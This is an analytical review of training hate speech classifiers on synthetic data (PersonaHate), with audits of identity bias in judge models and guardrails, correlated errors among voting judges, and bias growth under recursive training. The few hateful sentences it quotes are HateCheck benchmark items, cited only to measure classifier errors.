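The team tested classifiers on HateBenchSet and three collections of human-written posts: HateXplain, the Davidson set of tweets, and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. It removed posts labelled offensive but not hateful, which left 5,593 of Davidson's 24,783 tweets. Removing these posts makes the tests easier, because classifiers often mistake swearing for hate speech.

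DeBERTa-v3, a classifier with 184 million parameters and no earlier training on hate speech, reached an average F1 of 77.5 across the four tests after training on PersonaHate. It scored 88.9 on HateBenchSet, 71.3 on HateXplain, 78.8 on Davidson and 70.9 on Measuring Hate Speech. Casula and Tonelli got 71.4 on Measuring Hate Speech using 1,000 labelled posts and simple word edits, although they prepared the test data differently.

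The team also trained existing models further. The table shows their F1 scores before and after, and the last column averages the scores on the three human-written sets.

| Model | HateBenchSet | HateXplain | Davidson | Measuring Hate Speech | Human-written average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 75.4 → 86.8 | 63.5 → 65.0 | 73.6 → 79.0 | 71.8 → 70.8 | 69.6 → 71.6 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 78.1 → 87.1 | 63.7 → 65.7 | 71.9 → 74.6 | 71.8 → 69.2 | 69.1 → 69.8 |
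| LFTW-RoBERTa | 79.4 → 87.8 | 72.4 → 69.2 | 82.3 → 81.3 | 66.7 → 70.8 | 73.8 → 73.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 → 87.1 | 71.7 → 74.1 | 90.8 → 84.6 | 68.8 → 70.1 | 77.1 → 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 78.3 → 85.8 | 69.3 → 77.1 | 74.4 → 82.6 | 60.8 → 68.0 | 68.2 → 75.9 |

The first four models had already trained on toxic or hateful text, and most of their improvement came from HateBenchSet. LFTW-RoBERTa gained 8.4 points there but had no average gain on human-written posts. Cardiff-RoBERTa got slightly worse on human-written posts, mainly because it lost 6.2 points on Davidson. It had trained on 13 English hate speech datasets, and if Davidson was among them, the new training may have overwritten what it had learned about those tweets.

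HateBenchSet resembles the training data in ways that human-written posts don't. Language models wrote both datasets, about the same 34 groups, from a mix of prompts for positive and negative statements. Two researchers worked on both projects. Machine-written hate speech also seems easier to detect in general. Shen and colleagues found that all eight classifiers they tested had a higher F1 on HateBenchSet than on human-written posts. OpenAI's moderation model scored 0.852 on HateBenchSet and 0.632 on the human-written posts.

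Llama 3.1's results are the best evidence for PersonaHate. Its average over all four tests rose from 70.7 to 78.4, and it improved about as much on human-written posts as on HateBenchSet. Before training on PersonaHate, it was a general language model responding to a prompt, so it had more room to improve than the specialized classifiers. The smaller Llama 3.2 (3B) improved even more, from 47.9 to 78.7.

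The team didn't train Llama on human-labelled posts or an older synthetic dataset, so we don't know how much it would have gained from other training data. Any reasonable set of labelled examples might have taught it the distinction between hateful and harmless used in the test sets. The results show that a fully synthetic set can teach this distinction, but not that PersonaHate teaches it better than a smaller human-labelled set would.

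### More generators helped more than more groups

The team also trained DeBERTa-v3 on smaller sets with different numbers of groups and generators. The scores for these tests differ between the paper's text and its tables. The average F1 scores below, across the four test sets, are from the tables.

| Training texts | Groups | Generators | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 64.5 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 8 | 70.8 |
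| 2,000 | 34 | 8 | 72.6 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 72.4 |
| 10,000 | 34 | 1 | 74.7 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 8 | 76.4 |
| 67,452 | 34 | 8 | 77.5 |

With the number of texts held constant, going from one generator to eight added 6.3 points at the smaller size and 4.0 at the larger one. Covering all 34 groups added only 1.8 and 2.3. The paper attributes a gain of 10.2 points to group coverage, but that is the rise from 64.5 with 2,000 texts to 74.7 with 10,000, so some of it must come from the extra data.

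The gains from adding more text also shrank quickly. A set of 10,000 texts about five groups scored within about a point of the full set, which is nearly seven times as large. In a separate series of tests with all eight generators, 20,000 texts about 10 groups scored 74.3 and 34,000 texts about 17 groups scored 75.6, both below the 76.4 from 10,000 texts about five groups. The choice of groups, or chance, may therefore matter as much as the number of groups. A developer with a limited budget would probably do better to add a second or third generator than to produce more text with the first.

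These tests also confirm that HateBenchSet is easy for a classifier trained on similar text. Judging by the averages, a classifier trained on 2,000 texts by one generator about one group reached an F1 of about 84 on HateBenchSet. The same classifier scored 48.5 on Davidson.

### Weakly detected groups

To see whether PersonaHate helps with groups that a model handles badly, the team picked 12 of them for Qwen 2.5, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. It compared the untrained model with one trained on about 2,000 texts about the group in question and another trained on the full set. These are some of the F1 scores on HateBenchSet:

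| Target group | No training | 2,000 texts about the group | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically disabled people | 9.8 | 57.0 | 75.5 |
| Gay people | 18.6 | 47.7 | 68.0 |
| Women | 23.3 | 55.2 | 79.6 |
| Immigrants | 25.5 | 73.3 | 87.9 |
| Asian people | 29.2 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| Muslims | 37.9 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Men | 38.5 | 41.1 | 84.5 |
| Average of all 12 | 28.1 | 55.6 | 79.9 |

The team concludes that examples about other groups help more than concentrating on the weak one. But the full set was more than 30 times larger than each targeted set, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of volume. When the team trained DeBERTa-v3 on 2,000 texts, spreading them over all 34 groups instead of one added only 1.8 points. That test used a different model and covered all four datasets, but the result suggests that volume explains much of the 24-point gap here.

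A large volume of data is still useful if it is cheap to generate. Training on the full set raised the score for every group, though scores still ranged from 67.1 for texts about Asian people to 87.9 for texts about immigrants. HateBenchSet has only about 80 to 150 hateful texts about each of the 12 groups, so small differences between groups mean little.

### No false positive rates by group

Neither the paper nor its appendices give false positive rates for harmless texts about each group, before or after training. F1 by group can't replace them. Suppose a test has 100 hateful and 130 harmless texts about gay people. One classifier catches 80 of the hateful texts and wrongly flags 20 of the harmless ones. Another catches 95 and wrongly flags 42. Both have an F1 of 0.80, but their false positive rates are 15% and 32%.

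Some of the published figures suggest that DeBERTa-v3 raised more false alarms than Cardiff-RoBERTa did before its extra training. DeBERTa-v3's average F1 was only 1.0 point lower, but its average accuracy was 3.7 points lower (79.4% against 83.1%). If these were scores on a single dataset, DeBERTa-v3 would have missed about 5 fewer hateful texts per 100 texts tested and wrongly flagged about 8 more harmless ones. This estimate is rough because the scores are averages over four datasets, but it is consistent with the judges' own tendency to flag too much.

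Existing classifiers depend heavily on group names. Shen and colleagues blanked out the words of machine-written texts one at a time and recorded how much each classifier's score changed. The word "gay" had the largest influence on all three classifiers they tested this way, including Perspective and OpenAI's moderation model.

A threshold chosen for overall F1 can be very bad for one group. Becker and colleagues found that, at the threshold that gave Perspective its best overall F1, it correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. These counts probably come from the human-written posts they used for comparison, since their machine-written dataset had at most 486 texts per group. The problem didn't appear at the original study's threshold, and Becker and colleagues suspect their own choice of threshold caused it.

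HateCheck would have been a suitable test. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) used it to compare four detectors, along with GPT-HateCheck, a machine-written counterpart that covers the same seven groups. Running the classifiers in the table above on HateCheck before and after training would show whether PersonaHate reduces identity bias. The existing results measure how well the classifiers detect hate speech overall, but give little evidence of how they treat harmless mentions of these groups.

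### Adapting to new topics with 540 examples

Synthetic data should be most valuable when a new kind of abuse appears and nobody has labelled examples of it. The team tested this on New-Wave Hate, a benchmark of posts on six topics, such as anti-Asian abuse during the Covid-19 pandemic and the war between Russia and Ukraine. It used 200 personas to generate texts on these topics and had the judges label them, which yielded a balanced set of 540. These are the F1 scores on the benchmark:

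| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 63.2 | 69.9 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 61.1 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 61.0 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 69.8 | – |
| Qwen3 (32B), prompted | 68.3 | – |

Llama improved on all six topics, by 12 to 19 points, and beat GPT-4o-mini on four of them. That is a large gain from 540 synthetic texts, and it was measured on posts written by people. It fits earlier experiments, in which synthetic data helped most when developers had few examples or none.

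The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new topics. The team could have also trained the models on 540 PersonaHate texts about the original groups, which would have taught them the same labelling standard without the new topics. Differing definitions of hate speech may also have contributed. The judges' definition covers race, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and origin, but not age or views on masks and vaccines, which are three of the benchmark's topics. A prompted model that applied a similar definition would be right to pass many posts that the benchmark counts as hateful.

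The figures for at least one commercial model are also inconsistent. According to the paper's text, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 3% of the hateful posts about age, but the paper's table gives an F1 of 34.7 for the same topic. With a recall of 3%, F1 can't exceed about 6. The table may contain macro-F1, which also reflects how well the model recognizes harmless posts, or the two figures may come from different runs.

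### Small classifiers and prompted large models

A developer could skip the training set and ask a large language model whether each post is hateful. In the team's tests, this was usually more accurate but much slower.

| Model | Average F1, all four tests | Average F1, human-written tests | Texts per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, trained on PersonaHate | 77.5 | 73.7 | 520 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), trained on PersonaHate | 78.4 | 75.9 | 30 |
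| Cardiff-RoBERTa, trained on human-written data | 78.5 | 77.1 | 3,000 |
| Qwen3 (32B), prompted | 78.9 | 75.9 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B), prompted | 81.1 | 78.4 | 16.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 79.7 | 76.6 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 80.8 | 78.5 | 13.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 78.6 | 75.2 | 5.4 |

Across all four tests, DeBERTa-v3 came within 1.1 points of Claude Opus 4.6 and was 96 times as fast. Without HateBenchSet, DeBERTa-v3 was 4.7 points behind the larger Llama model and 4.8 behind Gemini. Cardiff-RoBERTa, which was trained on human-written data, was faster and more accurate than DeBERTa-v3 on human-written posts, though it would have an advantage on any test set that overlapped with its training data.

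Better general models don't always score higher on these tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 73.1, well below the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, because its F1 on Measuring Hate Speech was only 48.0, though it had the highest score of any model on HateXplain, 87.5. A model that applies a different definition of hate speech from the annotators' will lose points even if it interprets the text correctly, and training on examples is one way to teach it the intended definition.

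Atil and colleagues used human labels to compare small trained classifiers with large language models. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on about 10,000 posts and tested them on 982 others from the same sources. The two classifiers reached F1 scores of 0.78 and 0.79, compared with 0.77 for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.79 for OpenAI's o4-mini. The classifiers' precision was 0.77 and 0.76, while the three large models scored between 0.70 and 0.72. Small classifiers trained on human-labelled posts from the same sources as the test posts therefore had about the same F1 as much larger models and raised fewer false alarms.

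The speeds in the table depend on the setup. The team sent 16 requests at a time to the commercial models and ran the others on one A100 graphics processor, where the 8-billion-parameter Llama was slower than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. But *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) also reports a large gap in cost for general text classification. Small trained classifiers cost $5.73 to $10.44 per million requests on one dataset, while prompted large models cost $276 to $1,272.

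At high volume, this can limit which models a platform can use. Perspective's peak traffic is about 5,800 requests a second if spread evenly over the day. At the speeds the team measured, handling that traffic would take about 11 A100 processors with DeBERTa-v3, 123 with Qwen3, and 350 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

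## Identity errors in the models that label the data

A platform can avoid running large models on every post by having them label training data for a small classifier, as PersonaHate did with six judge models. If a judge misses more abuse of women than of other groups, or flags more harmless text about transgender people, the classifier learns those errors from the labels. Four audits from 2026 looked for such errors in language models and safety classifiers.

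### The same sentence about seven groups

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) had four language models classify the sentences in HateCheck. Their main test used 421 templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, that HateCheck fills with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. As in Jigsaw's template test, only the group changes within a template.

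All four models did well overall, with balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) between 0.953 and 0.966. To compare groups, Wang and Song subtracted the average error for the other six groups from each group's error on each template, then averaged the differences over all templates.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates where the verdict depended on the group | Extra misses, women | Extra misses, immigrants |
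|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 points | 0.8 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 points | −0.2 points |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 points | 2.9 points |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 points | −0.2 points |

Women lost protection in the first three models, and immigrants lost some in Hy4. The other figures for these two groups are too small to distinguish from zero. Hy4 missed about 30 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or 9%, compared with an average of roughly 1% for the other groups. MiniMax treated the groups most evenly but had the lowest balanced accuracy, so a developer who chose a judge by accuracy alone would have passed it over.

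The models also gave a short reason for each verdict. Hy4 attributed "I really can't stand women like you" to personal dislike of one individual, but labeled the same sentence hate speech against a group when it was about trans people. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the sentence about women. A model's stated reason may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

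Some of these verdicts are defensible. Hy4 missed "I really am just going to murder that woman", which HateCheck counts as hateful. "Woman" is the ordinary word for an adult female, so the sentence gives little evidence that her sex is the motive, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the victim's identity. This defense doesn't apply to "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also missed.

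Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt didn't eliminate the extra misses for women, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. They fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points in Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 in DeepSeek, and both changes could be noise. The definition mentions national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's extra misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 missed 13 hateful sentences that it had caught before, and its stated reason was that immigrants weren't on the definition's list.

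Over-flagging was a much smaller problem. GLM flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. That gap overstates its bias, because 8 of the 13 false alarms about Black people were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On identical templates, the excess was 3.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 7.8. At least on short, simple sentences, current models have largely fixed the fault found earlier in Perspective, which flagged nearly half of HateCheck's positive statements about these groups.

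The audit covers only four models, all from Chinese companies. HateCheck has also been public since 2020, and if the models were trained on its sentences, their errors on new text could be larger than the audit found.

### Web text that filters and guardrails flag

Developers also use safety models as filters, which remove text from a training set instead of labelling it. Stranisci and colleagues tested four filters and three guardrails (models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs) on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The filters were a list of slurs, a list of sexual words and two toxicity classifiers. These are some of the flag rates:

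| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 98.7% |
| List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 99.3% |

The researchers call this over-flagging, but the table doesn't show that the flags were wrong. It covers only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so it leaves out most ordinary mentions of each group. No filter had flagged another 257,210 sentences from the same pages, and the guardrails flagged only about 1.5% to 4.2% of those.

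The sentences also differed in content from group to group. Nearly all of those that mentioned Central Americans contained a word from the sexual list, which suggests that many came from pornography or escort advertisements. Differences in sexual content could also account for much of the gap between transgender and cisgender mentions. A guardrail that flagged 88% of sentences with a word on the list and 1% of the rest, whatever the group, would flag about 68% of the transgender mentions and 43% of the cisgender ones, almost exactly Qwen3Guard's rates. Qwen3Guard's flags matched the list only moderately well, so it can't have followed that rule closely, but the comparison has to control for sexual content before anyone can attribute the gap to identity.

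Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that guardrails had flagged. Many of the flags therefore look excessive, but the researchers had oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, and they don't break the result down by group. The students were also deciding what to remove from a language model's training data, not whether a post breaks a platform's rules. They would have kept an advertisement for call girls, for example, because removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented.

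The audit therefore shows which mentions these systems would remove from this collection, but not how many of those removals would be mistakes. A developer who used Llama Guard to clean a training set might still lose a larger share of the text about transgender people. Even if every removal followed the policy, the developer would need to check how many harmless examples remained for each group.

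### Reclaimed slurs and disputed labels

The other two audits concern reclaimed slurs and use the same 300 posts on which Chance and Chang tested ShieldGemma. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 people from the affected communities to label the posts for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. The annotators seldom agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, their average across all questions was 0.06 for the slur for Black people, 0.15 for the slur for gay people and 0.21 for the slur for women. No question scored above 0.33.

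The annotators had particular trouble deciding whether a use of a slur was reclaimed, even when told to assume that the author belonged to the group. Agreement on that question was −0.025 for the slur for Black people, no better than chance. The researchers recruited through professional networks for people in AI, so the annotators don't represent their communities. A broader sample might well disagree even more.

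Chance and Chang then compared all eight models' answers with the annotators' majority verdict on each post. Overall agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 again means chance agreement. For the slur for Black people, nearly every model scored below zero, and the best reached 0.04. Chance and Chang's view that this failure harms Black users most may be true, but these scores are weak evidence for it, because no model can reliably match a majority verdict when the annotators agree no more than chance would predict.

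The safety model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs and nearly every derogatory one. Its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts. If a team used it to label posts, a classifier trained on those labels would learn that these words are always abusive.

Where annotators disagree this much, a developer could keep the split instead of forcing one answer. The cross-entropy loss accepts fractions, so a post that three of five people consider abusive can be labeled 0.6. Judge models do not necessarily favor one group of annotators. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* that the choice of model, the prompt and the amount of human disagreement predicted a model's agreement with annotators much better than the annotators' demographics did. However, this only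 measures whose opinions the labels match, and a judge could do well on it while still missing abuse of women.

### From a judge's mistakes to a classifier's

Suppose a judge misses 10% of hateful posts about women and 1% of those about Muslims, a gap close to Hy4's on HateCheck. If a developer uses it to label 1,000 hateful posts about each group, it will mislabel 100 of the posts about women and 10 of those about Muslims.

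Errors that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones, as with failed label-flipping edits. If the 100 errors were random, the classifier would still score the hateful posts about women at about 0.9. But Hy4's errors clustered in certain kinds of sentence, such as plain expressions of dislike. Suppose 100 of the posts about women resemble "I can't stand women like you", and the judge passes 80 of these and 20 of the other 900. The judge still misses 10% of the posts overall, but the score that best fits its labels for the 100 similar posts is 0.2, so the classifier passes all of them.

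False alarms can outnumber missed hateful texts. Becker and colleagues checked their own judge model against the human labels in HateBenchSet. It labelled 748 of the 4,197 harmless texts hateful (18%) and 270 of the 3,641 hateful ones harmless (7%). At those rates, in a sample of 10,000 posts with 100 hateful ones, it would label about 1,760 harmless posts and about 92 hateful ones as hateful. Ordinary posts are probably easier to judge than HateBenchSet's statements about identity groups, so the real number of false alarms should be lower. But if the false alarms fell mainly on posts that mention gay people, a model trained on those labels would learn a strong identity bias.

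A developer who also uses the judge to label the test set won't see these errors, because the judge's mistakes will count as correct answers and a classifier that avoids them will lose points. Trying to correct the classifier with those labels can make matters worse. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) shows that when label errors differ by group, forcing a classifier to treat the groups equally according to the faulty labels can reduce both its accuracy and its fairness.

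### When voting helps

Developers often use several judges and take the majority verdict. If three judges each have an error rate of 10% and their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong on

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

of the posts, or 2.8%. If all three make the same errors, the majority is wrong on 10% of the posts, as often as one judge alone.

Most panels make some errors that all judges share and some that are independent. Suppose 5% of posts fool all three judges, and each judge also makes independent errors on a further 5%. The majority is then wrong about 5.8% of the time, and adding more judges of the same kind cannot bring that below 5%. Voting can also create a gap between groups. If each judge misses 10% of the abuse aimed at each of two groups, but the misses are shared for one group and independent for the other, the panel misses 10% for the first group and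 2.8% for the second.

Language models share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

Nine judges with an error correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

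*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges that compared pairs of answers. The ten were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and varying the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate their shared errors. Neither experiment involved moderation, so PersonaHate's six judges may have been either more independent than these or less.

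Wang and Song provide some evidence on hate speech. All four of their models misclassified the same 26 HateCheck sentences, compared with about 2.7 if the errors had been independent within each type of sentence. But 24 of the 26 were attacks on individuals or on groups without protected status, such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck doesn't count as hate speech. The errors on women were much less widely shared. Among templates that a model got right for other groups, GLM missed the sentence about women in only 6 and MiniMax in 2. Any three of the four models include GLM or MiniMax, so three or more could have missed the same sentence in at most 8 of these templates, compared with 30 for Hy4 alone. A vote among the models would therefore have missed fewer of these sentences than Hy4 did, though it might not have missed fewer than MiniMax.

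Having several models vote on a label can't remove a bias that they all share. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organizations, and all of them rated text in African American English lower than text in standard American English. This bias concerns the writer's dialect rather than a group named in the text, but a panel of these models would still carry it into the labels.

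### Do trained classifiers inherit identity errors?

The audits tested only the judge models, so it is an inference that classifiers trained on their labels would make the same errors. There is little direct evidence, and some of it suggests the effect is small.

The closest test predates today's language models. In *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021) used about 925,000 of the real comments that Jigsaw's crowd workers had labelled. They trained neural networks to imitate the human labels, stopped the training early so that the networks would make errors, and replaced 95% of the human labels with the networks' output. They then trained BERT classifiers either on the remaining human labels alone or on those labels and the networks' labels together.

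They measured bias with the average equality gap, which depends on how often a harmless comment that names a group scores higher than one that doesn't. Every classifier scored the comment naming a group higher between 67.7% and 68.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no bias, and the one trained only on human labels was the least biased. Adding 880,000 biased machine labels increased the bias by at most half a percentage point. But the labelling networks had learned from the same crowd workers, so they probably had much the same bias as the human labels. Labels from a judge with a different bias, such as Hy4's bias on women, might have changed the classifier more.

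Human labels can also pass on bias, so using human raters did not guarantee that ShieldGemma would avoid it. *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes* (Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze, 2022) found that annotators had labelled a disproportionate share of tweets in African American English as hateful or offensive, and that BERT classifiers reproduced this bias. Balancing the training data made the classifiers fairer on gender but not on race.

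In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine labels for only one target group, immigrants. They trained classifiers to detect anti-immigrant hostility in German TikTok comments, using labels from crowd workers, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Alibaba's Qwen3.5. On a test set with human labels, the classifiers reflected their labeller's general tendency to mark comments hostile. GPT-5.2 labelled 21.8% of the comments hostile, and the classifiers trained on its labels made 2.15 false alarms for every miss, nearly the same as the 2.13 with human labels. Qwen3.5 labelled 30.6% hostile, and its classifiers made 3.23 false alarms for every miss.

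In this study, about 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2 cost $28 and still produced better classifiers in three of four comparisons than 3,800 human labels costing $316. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 a single question, it labelled comments about welfare and economic competition hostile more often than people did, by 28.7 percentage points. Asking first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively, reduced the excess to 0.7 points, but for comments about border control the excess was still 49 points.

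Classifiers trained on machine labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with confidence above 0.9, compared with 11% to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would therefore catch fewer of these errors.

A model trained on another model's output can inherit that model's bias, but doesn't always. In an image experiment in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022), a model initially recognized gender about equally well across races. Training it to match a biased model's output improved its overall accuracy but made its performance less equal across races. *What is Left After Distillation?* (2024) reports that a smaller model trained on a larger one's output can be fairer than the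 larger one, based on tests that included the hate speech dataset HateXplain.

*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) traces individual errors in a different task, which is to find names of people, places and so on in text. For 78.9% of the names that the trained model missed, the language model that labelled its training data also made an error at the same point in the text. Some of this overlap probably comes from names that are difficult for any model, so the figure overstates how much the trained model learned from bad labels.

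Filtering a model's training data can also bias the labels later given to its output. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes a language model trained on text from which everything Perspective scored as even slightly toxic had been removed. Perspective still flagged some of the model's output, and 30.2% of those flagged texts contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% of the flagged texts from a model trained without the filter. One of the researchers read 50 flagged texts and judged 32% of them false positives and another 34% unclear. A likely explanation is that the filter removed most of the real abuse, so a larger share of the remaining flags were Perspective's mistakes about identity words. A developer who used those flags to label new training data would mark many harmless mentions of gay people as toxic.

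None of these experiments trained moderation classifiers on labels from different language models and compared the classifiers' errors across identity groups. Wang and Song's audit suggests a simple test. A team could have Hy4 and MiniMax label the same posts, train an identical classifier on each set of labels, and run both classifiers on the 421 templates. If the classifier trained on Hy4's labels missed more abuse of women, the difference would have to come from the labels.

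## Bias that grows when models train on their own output

A classifier trained on a judge model's labels can learn the judge's errors. If that classifier then labels data for its successor, or a generator trains on an earlier generator's text, errors can pass through many rounds and may grow. Most evidence on such loops comes from general language models and image models.

### Rare examples disappear first

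Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use the term model collapse for the damage that builds up when each model trains on the output of the one before. Early on, the models lose information about rare events. Later, their output varies little and barely resembles the original data. The early losses matter most for moderation, because developers generate synthetic data to get more examples of rare harms.

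The main cause is sampling. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 texts, 2 of which contain a particular kind of threat, and the next generator learns the exact share of each kind of text. When it writes 1,000 texts, the chance that none contains the threat is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%. Once the threat is missing from a training set, later generators have no examples to learn it from. The chance that it disappears within five rounds is about 54%. For a kind of abuse that starts with 50 examples, the chance is less than one in a million.

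Refusals would speed up the loss. In the earlier example of a generator that refused most specific threats, 91% of the threats it produced were vague. If the next generator learned from that output and refused at the same rates, the share would rise to 99%.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles. They then used the model to generate a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next model on it, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text (lower is better). The first model scored 34 on real articles, and later ones were worse by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers included a random 10% of the original data in every round, the later models were only slightly worse. Those runs also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the real data may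 not explain the whole difference.

### Keeping real data in the mix

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that such experiments discard data a developer would normally keep. They trained small language models on a set of children's stories. The loss on held-out stories rose when each round's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the original stories, so the "real" data in this test was also synthetic, though it came from outside the loop.

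They also proved a version of this result for linear regression. If new data replaces old, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If data accumulates, each round's output is a smaller share of the total, and the error added in round *i* shrinks as 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.65, so the error stays bounded. If a developer discards the old data but makes each synthetic set larger than the last, the error still grows without limit, though slowly.

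Rare features can disappear even when the average error stays bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with a model that generates faces. Even when data accumulated, the later faces varied by gender but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

Counting examples might not reveal the loss either. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained image generators on small mixtures of real and generated clothing pictures, adding noise to some of the generated ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. Similarly, the number of texts labelled "threat" in a moderation dataset could stay steady while the clearest threats disappeared.

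Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) cites a study in which a model collapsed even though just 1% of its training data was generated. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) concludes that recursive training can avoid collapse as long as every round includes real data. Some of the disagreement may come from how collapse is defined, since the proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues counts only unlimited growth in error. Severity also depends on the set-up, and *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later analyses that attribute the worst results to strong assumptions.

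### Gender bias over five rounds

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether bias grows before a model's general abilities decline. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 real biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. Over five rounds, the model then wrote new biographies for further training.

They generated the text in two ways. In the seeded runs, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so nearly half of the average text was human-written. In the few-shot runs, the model received three real biographies as examples and wrote a new one. The team also compared two training regimes. In the recursive regime, each round continued training the previous round's model. In the iterative regime, each round restarted from the same earlier model and trained it on text from the previous round's model.

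To measure bias, the team had the model choose between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as attorney and paralegal. If *d*ᵢ is the model's accuracy on men in profession *i* minus its accuracy on women, in percentage points, the equal-opportunity gap is

gap = √((1/28) Σ *d*ᵢ²).

In the recursive seeded run, the gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38. The SOFA bias score, which measures how much a model's probabilities for stereotyped statements depend on the group named, doubled from 0.509 to 1.020. Perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55 over the same rounds, but the team measured it on each round's own training text, so the improvement shows only that the model got better at predicting that text.

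Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias rises before other damage becomes apparent. They measured general ability with MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25. Every run started with a gap of 13.18 and an MMLU score of 42.14.

| Run | Gap, round 1 | Highest gap | Gap, round 5 | MMLU, round 1 | MMLU, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, seeded | 15.84 | 20.37 (round 4) | 19.38 | 41.97 | 32.08 |
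| Recursive, few-shot | 16.36 | 18.82 (round 2) | 13.45 | 40.55 | 24.63 |
| Iterative, seeded | 17.51 | 18.34 (round 4) | 17.92 | 42.16 | 39.14 |
| Iterative, few-shot | 16.39 | 19.66 (round 4) | 18.90 | 41.49 | 37.31 |
| Human text only | 12.57 | 12.57 (rounds 1 and 4) | 12.57 (round 4) | 40.31 | 34.57 (round 4) |

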